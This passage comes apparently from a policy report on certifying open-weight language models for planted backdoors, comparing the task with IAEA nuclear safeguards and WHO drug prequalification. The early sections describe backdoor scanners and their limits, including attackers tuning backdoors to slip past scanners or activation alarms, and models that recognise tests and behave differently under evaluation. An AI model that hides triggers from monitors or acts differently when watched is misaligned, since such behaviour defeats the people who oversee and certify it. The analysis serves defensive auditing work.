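Automatic scanners look for backdoors more directly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models. Models tend to memorize the examples used to train a backdoor into them, so the scanner gets the model to produce memorized text, looks for recurring phrases, and checks whether any of them changes the model's output and internal activity in the way triggers usually do. It doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behavior in advance.

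According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. This is a good result, but with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The method works best on fixed phrases and could miss a trigger that depends on context, such as a conversation about a particular election. It also relies on the model having memorized examples of the backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorized examples in one of their own backdoored models, only one of 512 random outputs touched on the backdoor.

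Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, got much less useful results from a different scanner. The scanner labeled four of five tampered models "backdoored", but labeled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". It could help an investigator decide where to look first, but a certifier could not use it to clear a model, because it cleared none.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose training a second model, presumed clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal behavior but not the hidden part. Testers then send both models a wide range of new prompts and examine those where their internal activity differs most. With the Harry Potter model, prompts containing the trigger stood out by a very wide margin, and related prompts stood out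 slightly. A tester who noticed that several odd results involved wizards would know to test more prompts on that theme. The method also detected political censorship in a Chinese model.

This method suits a certifier that trusts neither power, since it could check a Chinese model against an American one and vice versa. A backdoor shared by both is much less likely than a backdoor in one. But the researchers used models of around 7 billion parameters and deliberately included some prompts close to the triggers. The method also ranks prompts by how suspicious they are, so even a clean model will have a top-ranked prompt.

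### What interpretability can deliver in late 2026

Interpretability is the study of how a model works internally. If researchers could read a model as engineers read a program, a certifier could look for planted behavior directly. Two of the leading teams have moved away from that goal. Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to narrower practical problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team made a similar change, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, and now concentrates on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. This includes monitors that read a model's internal activity while it runs. Anthropic already uses such monitors, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

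Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that the field gave up on reading them too soon. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, understanding most neurons in a model that size would still leave many where someone could hide something.

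Some tools are already available for open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released code that reads out the concepts a model is using partway through an answer, with a demonstration on a Chinese model, Qwen3.6-27B. A certifier could use it to follow up a suspicious answer, but finding the first one is harder. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria separated prompts with a trigger from those without one almost perfectly, but they already knew the trigger. They also found that the internal features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control what the model does next.

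Other researchers have trained simple detectors that identify when a backdoored model is about to misbehave, with very high accuracy in the laboratory. These detectors work only once the trigger has arrived, which is too late for certification. A ministry that runs its own copy of the model could still use one as an alarm, although an attacker who knew about the alarm could train the backdoor to avoid setting it off.

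### Which negative claims a certifier can sign

"No backdoor found by these methods" can be a true statement even if the search was careless, so its value depends on how often the methods find a backdoor that is there. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor. After a clean report from a method that catches 58% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, the buyer should still put the chance at about 4.5%. If the method catches only 22%, the chance falls only to about 8%.

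The certifier therefore has to measure how often it finds backdoors, and open weights make this possible. An outside laboratory could plant backdoors in some copies of the model and give the certifier all the copies without saying which ones it had altered. A Chinese university and an American laboratory could each run such a trial. It would be expensive for a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it would show only how well the certifier finds the kinds of backdoors the testers thought of.

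| Statement | Can the certifier sign it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "This scanner found no trigger in the file with this hash" | Yes | Anyone with the scanner and the file can repeat the search |
| "In a blind trial on copies of this model, the scanner found 36 of 41 planted triggers" | Yes, after running the trial | It describes known backdoors, and the planters can confirm the count |
| "Code for customers in Tibet and Taiwan was no less secure than other code, to within 3 percentage points" | Yes, with enough answers | Testers can sample any context they can name |
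| "The chance that this model has a backdoor is below 1%" | No | Nobody knows how often attackers plant backdoors, or which kinds |
| "This model has no backdoor" | No | No known method can rule out every trigger |
| "The developer planted nothing" | No | An accident and a deliberate act can produce the same weights |

Supporting the third statement would take roughly 1,300 independent answers for each context, about five times as many as CrowdStrike collected. The developer's training records might make the last statement easier to investigate.

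A certificate should also give the date of the search. Before releasing a model, an attacker can run a published scanner on it and keep adjusting the backdoor until the scanner misses it. But the certifier can scan the released file again with every new tool, and the attacker can no longer change that file. A model that has passed three years of searches with new methods deserves more confidence than one that passed only on the day of its release, though few people may still be using it by then.

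If the certifier finds a backdoor, it can report it without any of these reservations. It can publish the hash and the trigger so that anyone can test the trigger on their own copy. It should probably warn the model's known users first, because anyone who reads the announcement could use the trigger against copies that are still running.

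## What the weights do not show: access to the developer and the IAEA precedent

A certifier can scan a released model for years, but the file contains no record of how the developer made it. The developer knows what went into the training data, which versions it held back and which tests the model failed before release. A certifier has to ask for this information, and the developer may refuse or answer selectively. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, has dealt with reluctant owners of nuclear facilities for decades, and many people who want international oversight of AI treat it as a precedent.

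### How nuclear safeguards work

Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to build them by joining the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). They also accept safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and monitoring that the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology.

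The IAEA's process begins with a declaration in which a government lists its nuclear facilities, describes their design and reports how much uranium and plutonium each one holds. Iran, for example, has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

Each facility then keeps accounts of its nuclear material. If a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 280, it should have 520 left. If it can find only 518, inspectors call the other two kilograms "material unaccounted for". Scales and chemical analyses are never exact, so a gap needn't mean theft. Inspectors compare it with the measurement error they would expect.

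An operator can also falsify the accounts, so inspectors visit, choose containers at random and compare their own measurements with the operator's records. Before they leave, they close some containers with tamper-evident seals and set up cameras where material could be removed. If a seal is intact at the next visit, they don't need to measure the contents again. They call this continuity of knowledge, and if they lose it, they have to start measuring from scratch.

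Each year, the IAEA draws either a stronger or a weaker conclusion about each country. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 countries. For 61 others that had accepted the same wide inspections, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. According to a 2026 EU statement, the number of countries with the stronger conclusion was still 75, and 63 were under evaluation.

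### How many containers to open

Suppose a store holds N containers and the operator has falsified the records of d of them. Inspectors open n containers at random, and accept a probability β of missing every falsified one. Each falsified container has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. If these chances are roughly independent, all d stay out with probability (1 − n/N)ᵈ. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives

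n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

With 100 containers, 10 of them falsified, and a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1 and

n ≈ 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)) ≈ 20.6

so the inspectors open 21. The formula errs slightly on the safe side, because every honest container they set aside makes the next one more likely to be false. An exact calculation gives 20. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact method never saves the IAEA more than three containers in any case that matters for safeguards.

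Inspectors can calculate d from the amount of material whose theft they want to detect. An IAEA statistical manual (1982) gives the example of a store of 360 containers, each holding 0.375 kilograms of plutonium. Eight kilograms, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb, would fill about 21 containers, so d is about 21. For a 95% chance of detecting a theft that large, inspectors need to open 48 containers. In a store of 12,000 containers of low-enriched uranium, where a thief would have to take 75, they need to open 470, or less than 4%.

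A clever thief would take a little from many containers instead of emptying a few. Tipping a container, the manual's example of a crude check, might show that it is half empty but not that a tenth is missing. The remedy described by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* is to check many containers quickly and measure progressively smaller samples with better instruments. Having people recheck a sample of an automated grader's decisions works in much the same way.

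### From containers to prompts

The formula works because inspectors know N and because a bomb takes kilograms of material, which sets a minimum for d. Inspectors can also open a container and measure its contents carefully to determine whether the record is true.

A language model has no useful N, since people can type practically anything into it. A backdoor needs only one trigger, so d can be 1. The formula then becomes n = N(1 − β), and a 90% chance of detection requires testing 90% of all possible inputs. For the three-token trigger in the earlier example, that is 900 trillion sequences. If a million sequences triggered the backdoor, testing 2.3 billion would be enough, but only the attacker knows d.

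Models can also recognize tests, with up to 80% accuracy in research cited in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026). A model could therefore behave differently while it is being certified, a problem the IAEA doesn't face when it weighs uranium.

Sampling still works for ordinary failures, which are spread over many prompts. For these failures, the nuclear formula gives nearly the same result as the rule of three.

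### Iraq and the buildings nobody had declared

Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted safeguards. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited its research center at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War in 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret program to enrich uranium, partly in undeclared buildings at the same site. Iraq's accounts of the declared material had been accurate, and better sampling wouldn't have revealed the program, because inspectors sampled only from declared containers.

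In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement meant to close this gap. A country that adopts it reports on related work, such as making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can make short-notice visits to places outside the declared facilities and take swabs, which can reveal tiny traces of uranium. Every country with the IAEA's stronger conclusion has this protocol in force.

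But the protocol is voluntary, so, as Rost notes, the countries that cause the most concern can decline it. Iran applied it provisionally but stopped in February 2021. The IAEA has stated that until Iran applies the protocol again, the agency cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material.

### Iran since June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material at several sites. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on June 22. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the inspectors have still not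 seen the plant and don't know exactly where it is.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% on the day the bombing started, a short technical step from the 90% needed for weapons. It had verified all but eight kilograms. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, has warned that the material could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors would normally check such material every month, but in June 2026 the IAEA reported that it could give no information on "the current size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile". The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) still describes Iran as "maintaining" 440.9 kilograms in November 2026, although that figure is an estimate for a single day 17 months earlier.

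Iran blames the attacks for its lack of cooperation with the IAEA. In mid-2025 it passed a law suspending cooperation, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, and in February 2026 it called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while the threats continued. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28. A foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), said Iran had committed no violation and that what others called non-compliance was a result of the strikes. After the United States offered up to $20 million for information on the nuclear program, Iran also wrote to the IAEA to stress that inspection data must stay confidential.

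The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". They argue that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites and that the inspectors have long been ready to return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA's legal position is that a country may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

Each account leaves something out. The Board's finding of June 12 came a day before the first bomb fell and concerned years of earlier conduct, so the strikes can't explain it. The strikes do explain how the inspectors lost track of the uranium. Until then they had been verifying nearly all of the declared stock, and the IAEA itself withdrew them for their safety. Newsday reported that by February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except for a power plant still under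 construction. Inspectors may well be able to enter the bombed sites immediately, as the Western governments say, but one of the four governments asking Iran to show what survived had bombed those sites, and Iran has some reason to fear that the answer would help plan the next strike.

The Board votes on how to respond to the inspectors' findings, and members vote with their usual allies. In November 2025, China, Russia and Niger opposed a resolution that called on Iran to comply, and 12 members abstained, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The same day, Iran ended an agreement with Grossi on how inspections could resume. In September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. China and Russia can veto sanctions there, so Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to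 grant access* (2026) describes the move as largely symbolic.

The IAEA has been careful in how it words its findings on Iran. In January 2026 it warned Iran that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that Iran's declared material was still in peaceful use. It did not accuse Iran of moving the material to a weapons program. An AI certifier will also need to distinguish between finding a fault and being unable to check for one, especially when a hostile government would like to treat the two as the same.

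### What only the developer can supply

A certifier of open-weight models would avoid the IAEA's worst problem, which is losing access to what it inspects. The longer IAEA inspectors are absent from Iran, the less they know about where its uranium is, because someone may be moving it. A released model does not change, and neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government could stop a certifier from testing Kimi K3.1 Pro.

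The released file is still only what the developer has chosen to declare. The rest needs the developer's consent:

| What the certifier would like | Why it matters | How far the certifier can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | May contain poisoned documents or leaked test questions | Partly, by repeating stretches of the training |
| Written rules for the model's behavior | Could show whether a political slant was intended | Partly, by comparing the rules with the model's answers |
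| Earlier and unreleased versions | Show what each stage of training changed | Fairly well once it has the files, but it can't know whether it has all of them |
| Internal test results | Reveal faults the developer already knows about | Well for the results it receives, hardly at all for any left out |
| Complaints and incident reports | Show how the model fails in real use | Partly, by asking customers |

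Some developers publish parts of this voluntarily. For instance, several Chinese companies have released both the finished model and its "base" version, from before it was trained to act as an assistant.

The nuclear formula is useful again for training data, because documents can be counted. Suppose a developer trained a model on a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, the number that was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. For a 90% chance of drawing at least one, the certifier needs

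n ≈ 10⁹ × (1 − 0.1^(1/250)) ≈ 9.2 million

documents, or just under 1% of the total. People couldn't read that many, but another AI model could. It would also have to recognize a poisoned document, which is easy if the text turns into gibberish halfway through and much harder if it looks like an ordinary web page.

This search would help an honest developer who had unknowingly collected poisoned pages, but a dishonest one would delete them from the copy it handed over, leaving the certifier in the position of the inspectors at Tuwaitha. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a partial remedy in which the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and an auditor repeats a few stretches of training with the declared data to see whether the results match. The method takes a lot of computing power, and 250 missing documents might change the model too little for the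 auditor to notice.

Internal test results have the same weakness. If a developer reports that its model wrote working exploits in 3 of 100 cases, the certifier can rerun the test on the released file and catch a lie, but it can't rerun a test it has never heard of. The developer could make omissions harder by posting a numbered hash of each test report in a public log, as the certifier could for its question sets, but a test that nobody logged would still go undetected.

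Access to unreleased versions matters partly because a developer cannot recall an open model once it is released. Without that access, a certifier can start work only after the release. A few weeks' access beforehand would let the certifier report a serious fault while the developer could still repair it.

Governments much more powerful than a new international body have struggled to get this kind of access. Huawei took years to give the evaluators in Banbury its full source code, although its British sales depended on their approval. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, but only when companies agree. Rost points out that the institute can't compel companies to disclose anything, and that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company declines. American authorities got a promise of early access from Anthropic after the June 2026 order, but a non-aligned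 certifier would have no such leverage.

Developers have ordinary reasons to refuse access. Disclosing training data can expose them to copyright lawsuits, and their methods are valuable to competitors. They would also share some of Iran's worry about confidentiality. A Chinese company may suspect that an international body's American staff will pass its records to Washington, and an American company may have the same suspicion about Chinese staff and Beijing. The certifier could reduce the risk by reading sensitive records on the developer's premises and taking away only its findings, but readers of the certificate would then have to trust the people who read the records.

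### The case against an "IAEA for AI"

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an IAEA for AI, and most of those stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium and changes faster than institutions can follow. Private companies build most of it, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programs. Governments don't agree about the dangers of AI as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its own rules.

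Most of these critics have in mind an agency that would stop anyone from secretly building dangerous AI. Some of their objections are weaker against a body that only certifies published models. The developer has already put the model online, so the body doesn't have to find it. The body can enforce its rules by refusing to certify a model, so it doesn't need the Security Council. Governments that disagree about whether AI threatens humanity can still agree to measure how often a model writes insecure code.

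The objections about speed and private companies are stronger. An enrichment plant takes years to build and then stays where it is, whereas a new model can be out of date within months. Safeguards agreements also bind governments under international law. The NPT requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal, and North Korea had to announce its withdrawal in 2003. A company that had cooperated voluntarily could stop without notice.

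Some researchers reply that AI does have a countable ingredient in chips. Hatz cites Baker's argument that checking AI agreements could become no harder than checking nuclear ones if inspectors focus on hardware and develop their methods early. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that the supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than that for nuclear equipment. Many steps depend on one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear item. Belfield acknowledges that the case would weaken if better algorithms or new ways of spreading out training made huge data centers less important.

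Counting chips might reveal that somebody is training a large model, but not how the model behaves, which is what a ministry wants to know. It also can't contain a model once the weights are public. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, observe that released weights have no close nuclear parallel. Public weights are a serious problem for a treaty meant to stop dangerous AI from spreading, but they help a certifier.

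Belfield's plan, in which countries would need approved AI regulation before they could import advanced chips, would also suit a non-aligned body badly because it builds on American-led export controls. Hatz recounts a similar problem with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

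Rost's more basic objection is that tests can show that an AI model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can count centrifuges and measure uranium without being as capable as the people who built the plant. In Rost's view, an agency that copied the IAEA's structure without solving the testing problem would lack what makes nuclear findings believable.

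This is right about claims of absence, and backdoors are an extreme case. But the IAEA can't prove absence either. Its sampling has an agreed chance of missing a theft, and it vouches for the absence of undeclared material in only 75 countries, after wide access and years of evaluation. Its advantage is that a bomb needs a known minimum of material, which limits how much the agency can overlook. An AI certifier has no such minimum, which is another reason to keep its statements narrow.

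The body could also copy the IAEA's two levels of conclusion. The basic certificate would cover tests of the released file, which no developer can prevent. A fuller certificate would require the developer to open its training data, test log and unreleased versions, and would list anything the developer had refused to show. A refusal wouldn't prove that the model was faulty. Many good developers would probably settle for the basic certificate, since they would have little reason to open their records unless large buyers insisted on the fuller one.

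## From test result to market: how WHO prequalification gained force

Drug manufacturers open their records to an international body because large buyers insist on it. WHO can't license or ban a medicine, but through a procedure called prequalification, it assesses health products and lists those that pass as fit for international purchase. The list held more than 1,700 products at the end of 2025, according to WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026). About 70% of the world's countries have weak or inadequate systems for overseeing medicines and vaccines. The countries that rely on the list are in much the same position as those that would want a neutral AI certificate.

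### From invitation to delisting

WHO starts by publishing an invitation that describes the products it wants by ingredient, strength and form. The invitation doesn't name manufacturers, so any company with a matching product can apply. WHO (2026) issued one for tuberculosis medicines with UNICEF, Unitaid and the Global Drug Facility, which buy such medicines or help pay for them. Applicants therefore know from the start that there are buyers for these medicines.

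The company then submits a dossier. *A quiet revolution in global public health* ('t Hoen, Hogerzeil and colleagues, 2014) describes what the dossier must contain for a generic drug, meaning a copy of another company's product. The company has to document the purity of the ingredients, show that the tablets stay stable in tropical climates, and supply a bioequivalence study, which uses blood measurements from healthy volunteers to check whether they absorb the drug as well as the original. Assessors from rich and poor countries review the dossier. If they are satisfied, WHO inspects the factory and, where necessary, the laboratory that ran the study.

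A product that passes goes on a public list, and WHO publishes summaries of its assessment and inspection reports. Each country still has to authorize the product. According to Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification*, authorization takes about two years, but a median of 90 days when WHO shares its assessment with the national regulator under a special procedure.

After WHO lists a product, the manufacturer must report relevant changes, and inspectors may return every three to five years. WHO can also remove a product from the list, but by about 2013 it had removed only 20 of more than 350 medicines, most of them at the manufacturer's request.

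A certifier of open models could skip much of this work. WHO inspects factories because next month's tablets may differ from the ones in the study, whereas all copies of a model with the same hash are identical. The dossier would matter mainly for the fuller certificate, which covers training data and internal tests.

Prequalification is also slow. Santos and Fletcher (2022), in *Despite Reforms, WHO 'Prequalification' Program for Vital Medicines and Diagnostics Is Inconsistent*, reported on a review of two dozen products in which full assessments averaged 17 months and shortened ones averaged six. Even six months would have been too long for Kimi K3. But some of WHO's delays come from incomplete dossiers, whereas an AI certifier can download the finished model and start testing the same day. The review also criticized WHO for not publishing how many applications it receives, so outsiders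 can't work out how many fail. An AI certifier should publish its refusals as well as its certificates.

### Cheap drugs from a country that buyers doubted

In 1999 a South African research group tested ten samples of combination tablets for tuberculosis. Simple tests found the key ingredient, rifampicin, but more sophisticated tests showed that patients' intestines didn't absorb it from six of the ten samples, which made it useless. After receiving the results, WHO decided it had to start checking medicines. The Global Drug Facility, which supplies tuberculosis drugs, was slow to accept the findings and kept buying without adequate checks.

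In 2000 the patent holders charged $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year for HIV drugs, and only one in a thousand people with HIV in Africa could get treatment. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug treatment for $350 a year. Most international buyers doubted that India's regulators could verify its quality, so WHO began to assess such drugs itself. A buyer of an open Chinese model faces a similar problem today. As with Cipla's drugs, competitors in a richer country would like the cheaper product to fail.

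WHO published its first list of HIV medicines in 2002, and the trade federation of the large drug companies soon questioned whether its standards were strict enough. The dispute grew in December 2003, when WHO prequalified Cipla's pill combining three HIV drugs. The pill cost less than $140 a year, while a similar brand-name treatment cost at least $562 and required six pills a day. Three different companies had developed the drugs and none made a combined pill, so WHO had no original to compare Cipla's with. Industry groups demanded new clinical trials. Randall Tobias, a former chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, ran PEPFAR, the American government's AIDS program. He said the generics might or might not be exact copies of the American drugs, and that "nobody really knows". PEPFAR would pay only for brand-name products.

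In March 2004, regulators from 23 countries settled the scientific question at a conference in Botswana co-sponsored by the US health department. They agreed that if doctors already used three drugs together successfully, a pill combining the same doses needed no new clinical trials. The manufacturer only had to show that the pill produced the same blood levels as the three drugs taken separately, so anyone who doubted a particular pill could test it by measuring those levels.

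The US government still didn't accept WHO's list. In 2004 its drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), opened a separate approval route for generic HIV drugs that PEPFAR might buy. 't Hoen and colleagues write that this duplicated WHO's work and delayed PEPFAR's use of the recommended combinations by two years, because the FDA approved no generic combination pill until 2006.

The FDA's rival approval route also helped WHO. By the end of 2009, WHO had approved 19 three-in-one pills and the FDA had approved 15 combination pills, according to *Intervening in global markets to improve access to HIV/AIDS treatment*. The regulator of a skeptical government had examined the same kind of product and reached similar conclusions, which was better evidence for WHO's judgment than WHO's own assurances. The two agencies agreed in 2011 to exchange confidential information, and the American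 aid agency USAID later accepted prequalification as a quality standard.

### The delistings of 2004

In May 2004 WHO inspectors examined bioequivalence studies that a contract laboratory in Mumbai had run for Cipla. They found serious deficiencies and suspected fraud. WHO had earlier accepted the same studies based on paperwork, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *WHO removes two AIDS medicines from prequalified products list*. Regulators didn't yet routinely inspect such laboratories. A European rule calling for inspections had taken effect only on May 1, according to Sudan Tribune's *Three aids medicines will be removed from prequalification list this week*.

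The inspectors had found no good evidence that Cipla's tablets were equivalent to the originals. Regulators, health workers and patients mistook this for a finding that the tablets were worse, much as governments now mistake an IAEA report of missing access for an accusation.

WHO was already under attack from some rich countries, which objected to its listing generics, and from activists, who accused it of setting standards that kept most generics out. Its Executive Board was meeting when the inspectors telephoned, and an announcement could have derailed the discussions. WHO waited for written confirmation, which gave the delegates time to leave. It removed two Cipla products containing the HIV drug lamivudine from its prequalification list on May 27. The removal became widely known only when the New York Times reported it, according to aidsmap's *WHO removes Cipla AZT, 3TC products from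 prequalification list*.

't Hoen and colleagues present the delay as sensible, but one of them, Hogerzeil, directed WHO's medicines policy department in 2004, so they are partly defending his work. An AI certifier could avoid suspicion about delays by setting in advance the maximum number of days between confirming a finding and publishing it.

In August WHO removed three products made by another Indian company, Ranbaxy, from its list after inspecting the laboratories Ranbaxy had used (aidsmap's *WHO removes three Ranbaxy antiretrovirals from prequalification list*). By the end of November Ranbaxy had withdrawn several more. i-Base, an HIV information service, listed six products that a third company, Hetero, had withdrawn.

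These removals came when WHO was trying to increase the number of people receiving HIV drugs in developing countries from 440,000 in June 2004 to three million by the end of 2005. UNICEF refused a consignment that the supplier had already shipped, and national AIDS programs struggled to find substitutes. But Cipla's three-in-one pill met the equivalence standards and stayed on the list, as NATAP reported. In July WHO listed another lamivudine tablet, which gave buyers a choice of four manufacturers for that drug (Manufacturing Chemist's *WHO adds four AIDS medicines to prequalified list*).

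Cipla ran new studies, and WHO put both products back on the list on November 30, about six months after removing them. 't Hoen and colleagues say Cipla did not submit genuine studies. But *UN health agency reinstates two de-listed AIDS antiretroviral drugs* (UN News, 2004) and i-Base reported the reinstatement, and they are probably right.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the removal showed that WHO's monitoring worked, and The Lancet, a medical journal, wrote that the program had "teeth that can bite rapidly". 't Hoen and colleagues believe that opposition faded as WHO proved its independence. That may be true of some critics, but the American government kept its separate route for years. The government also had a financial reason to accept generics, which saved its AIDS program, PEPFAR, $1.1 billion over six years. The delistings were probably most persuasive to people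 who had not yet taken sides, because WHO had acted against products it was thought to favor.

### The buyers behind the list

'T Hoen and colleagues credit the program's survival mainly to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which began work in 2002. The Fund paid only for medicines that WHO had prequalified or that a "stringent" regulator, such as the FDA or the European Medicines Agency, had approved. Companies with neither approval lost much of the public market. By 2012, 6.5 million of the 8 million people on HIV treatment were taking prequalified drugs. The price of the main combination pills fell from $484 per person in 2002 to $88 in 2008, although larger orders would probably have lowered it anyway.

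The buyers began organizing before the list existed. From 1996 the drug advisers of WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank met every six months and repeatedly discussed the problem that UN agencies had different quality requirements. In 2001 they endorsed prequalification as a joint project. Without a joint project, a manufacturer that failed one agency's checks could have kept selling to another.

WHO still depends on large buyers to enforce prequalification. Its *Public announcement to TB in vitro diagnostics manufacturers* gives makers of certain molecular tuberculosis tests until December 31, 2026 to get them prequalified. After that date, UN agencies will not buy tests that lack either prequalification or a WHO recommendation. India's 5Gi had no such buyer. The tuberculosis tablets of 1999 are an even clearer case, since alarming test results changed little while the main buyers ignored them.

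### WHO's assessment of tuberculosis software

WHO has already assessed one kind of AI in a similar way. Computer-aided detection software scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. Health programs choose a threshold, and people whose X-rays score above it get a laboratory test, usually of sputum (coughed-up mucus). The software's sensitivity is the share of people with tuberculosis whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but sends more people without the disease for tests.

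WHO first recommended such software in 2021, after independent evaluations of three products. According to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, developers could not use the evaluators' X-rays to train their software, and the expert panel did not know which brand was which. The evaluators set each product's threshold to catch 90% of laboratory-confirmed cases. In screening, the software then had a specificity of 23% to 66%, compared with 14% to 63% for human readers. The panel saw little difference between the two. WHO's recommendation also covers later products that independent tests show to be "not inferior" to the original three.

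By 2024 all three had newer versions, and many competitors had appeared. WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software for testing by FIND, a diagnostics foundation in Geneva. Six products met the standard, as EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reported. In 2026 WHO began a prequalification pilot. The pilot covers only software that replaces a human reader and that WHO's disease experts have already endorsed, according to WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices*.

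WHO (2024) drafted a specification for this software in February 2024 and appears not to have published a final version. Under the draft, manufacturers must prove accuracy on X-rays they did not use for training, from at least two of WHO's six regions. They must compare the software with laboratory results and with at least three radiologists. The X-rays should also include enough people from groups for whom the software might work less well, such as people who have HIV or have had tuberculosis before.

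The draft explains how many people a study needs. Suppose radiologists catch 90% of cases, and WHO wants good evidence that the software is less than 10 percentage points worse. If the software is really 1 point worse, a study with 257 confirmed cases has a 90% chance of showing that it meets this limit. If it is 5 points worse, the study needs 758 cases, because the true figure is closer to the limit. In a screening program where 2% of people have tuberculosis, researchers have to examine thousands of people to find enough cases:

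| Type of study | Share with tuberculosis | Recommended minimum | Needed if the software is 5 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening people who have not sought care | 2% | 15,350 people (about 307 cases) | 41,900 people |
| Sorting patients at a clinic | 10% | 3,100 people (about 310 cases) | 8,280 people |
| Stored X-rays with known diagnoses | Chosen by the researchers | 760 with the disease, 1,500 without | 758 with the disease |

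WHO's draft describes the 5-point gap as more realistic because thresholds drift in ordinary use, but it assumes that gap only for stored X-rays and a 1-point gap for the other two studies. A study of the recommended size could therefore easily fail to show that an acceptable product was acceptable. An AI certifier comparing a model with human workers would also have to choose which gap to assume when setting its sample size, and should publish that assumption so that others can check it.

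New versions are a further difficulty. The draft asks the manufacturer to name the exact version it tested, list later changes and explain why the old results still apply. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, show why that explanation needs checking. They ran two versions of one of the three original products on X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tested positive for tuberculosis. At the threshold chosen for the old version, the new one detected 17 more cases but meant laboratory tests for 570 more people. Specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. After the researchers raised the threshold, the two versions performed about equally well.

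The new version was slightly better overall, so a buyer who read only the headline accuracy score would have expected an improvement. But a clinic that installed it without changing the threshold could have overwhelmed its laboratory. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* found that two versions of another product also needed different thresholds. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, recommend retesting after any substantive update and checking performance locally.

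A new hash would not show whether a change to an open model mattered, so the certifier should run at least a short test on every new version it lists, even if the developer calls the change minor.

### Why a general model is harder

Tuberculosis software takes in one kind of image and produces a score for one disease. A laboratory can then test whether the patient has the disease, and the result doesn't depend on politics or on an AI grader. Radiologists' performance is a natural pass mark. Patients also have no reason to alter their X-rays to fool the software, whereas many people try to get around a language model's protections.

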